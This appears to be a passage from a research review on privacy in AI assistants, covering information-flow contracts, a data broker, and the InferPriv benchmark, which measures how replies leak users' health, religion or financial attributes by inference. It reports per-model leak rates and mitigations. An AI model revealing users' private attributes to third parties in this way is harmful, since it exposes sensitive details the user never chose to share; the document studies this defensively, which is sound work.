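Agents complete 18 percentage points fewer tasks with contracts than with raw sharing. The broker recovers most of the loss by doing the private calculation itself, which happened in 41.6% of cases. But the broker has to see the private data, and someone still has to decide which results it may return. The broker was less useful in the MAGPIE runs, where the other agents often failed to continue from its short answer.

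A smaller test suggests that code should also write the final message. In 50 live scenarios, agents that wrote their own text from the permitted fields completed 64% of tasks, with errors in formatting and copying values. When ordinary code assembled the message from the same fields, the agents completed 100%. The researchers' checks detected no leaks in either version.

### What recipients can infer from free text

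Most assistants write their own replies rather than choosing from a list of prepared messages. *InferPriv* (Huang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) measures what such replies reveal about users when the assistant remembers personal details. The benchmark has ten fictional users, ten sensitive attributes and ten routine tasks, such as booking a hotel or arranging a company dinner. The attributes include type 1 diabetes, pregnancy, Judaism and financial distress. Each test adds three records about one attribute to a user's ordinary memories. The benchmark scores leaks only on tasks that the assistant can complete without meeting any requirement stated in those records.

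A separate model, GPT-5.6 Luna, then played the recipient, reading the reply and making at most three guesses about the writer's private attributes. Because the recipient could guess correctly by luck, Huang and colleagues repeated every test without the three records and subtracted the leaks found in those runs. This is much like the two-run comparison behind noninterference.

The table shows results when the assistant's instructions warned it not to overshare. "Stated" means that the reply contained a word from a list of names for the attribute, and "inferred" means that the recipient's first guess was correct:

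| Assistant | Stated | Inferred | Inferred without the warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.0% | 21.0% | 35.8% |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 0.9% | 14.6% | 23.5% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.0% | 13.0% | 16.6% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 2.9% | 23.9% | 53.7% |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 14.7% | 33.4% | 59.7% |

The warning helped every model, and the assistants still met 90% to 96% of the tasks' requirements. But even assistants that never named the attribute often revealed it. For a user with diabetes, an assistant might ask a hotel for a low-sugar breakfast and a refrigerator for medical supplies. For a user with high blood pressure, it might ask for a low-sodium dinner. A filter that searches for forbidden words would pass both messages.

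Some of these "inferred" leaks are fairly obvious. For example, a reply that mentions insulin counts as an inference because the list of words for diabetes doesn't include "insulin". The percentages also describe the worst of five replies, so the rate for a single reply could be as low as about a fifth of the figures shown. But the figures may also understate what a recipient could learn, because they depend on one model's guesses from one reply at a time. A recipient who knew the user or combined several replies could infer more.

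Longer reasoning made little difference. With the warning in place, GPT-6.1 Sol leaked attributes by inference in 24.8% of tests at low reasoning effort, 21.0% at medium and 23.9% at high. Removing the attribute's name from memory also barely changed the rate, which was 20.6% instead of 21.0% across all attributes. For example, a tax record that listed glucose monitors and insulin, but no diagnosis, still led the assistant to make requests that hinted at the diagnosis.

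Huang and colleagues suggest asking only whether the room has a refrigerator, without mentioning medication. This request still reveals something, since not every guest asks for a refrigerator, but it has many more possible explanations. They also suggest removing unneeded sensitive memories before the assistant starts to write. A reply can't depend on a record the model never received, so this would give noninterference for that record, provided no other memory hints at it. Someone or something must then decide which memories each task needs.
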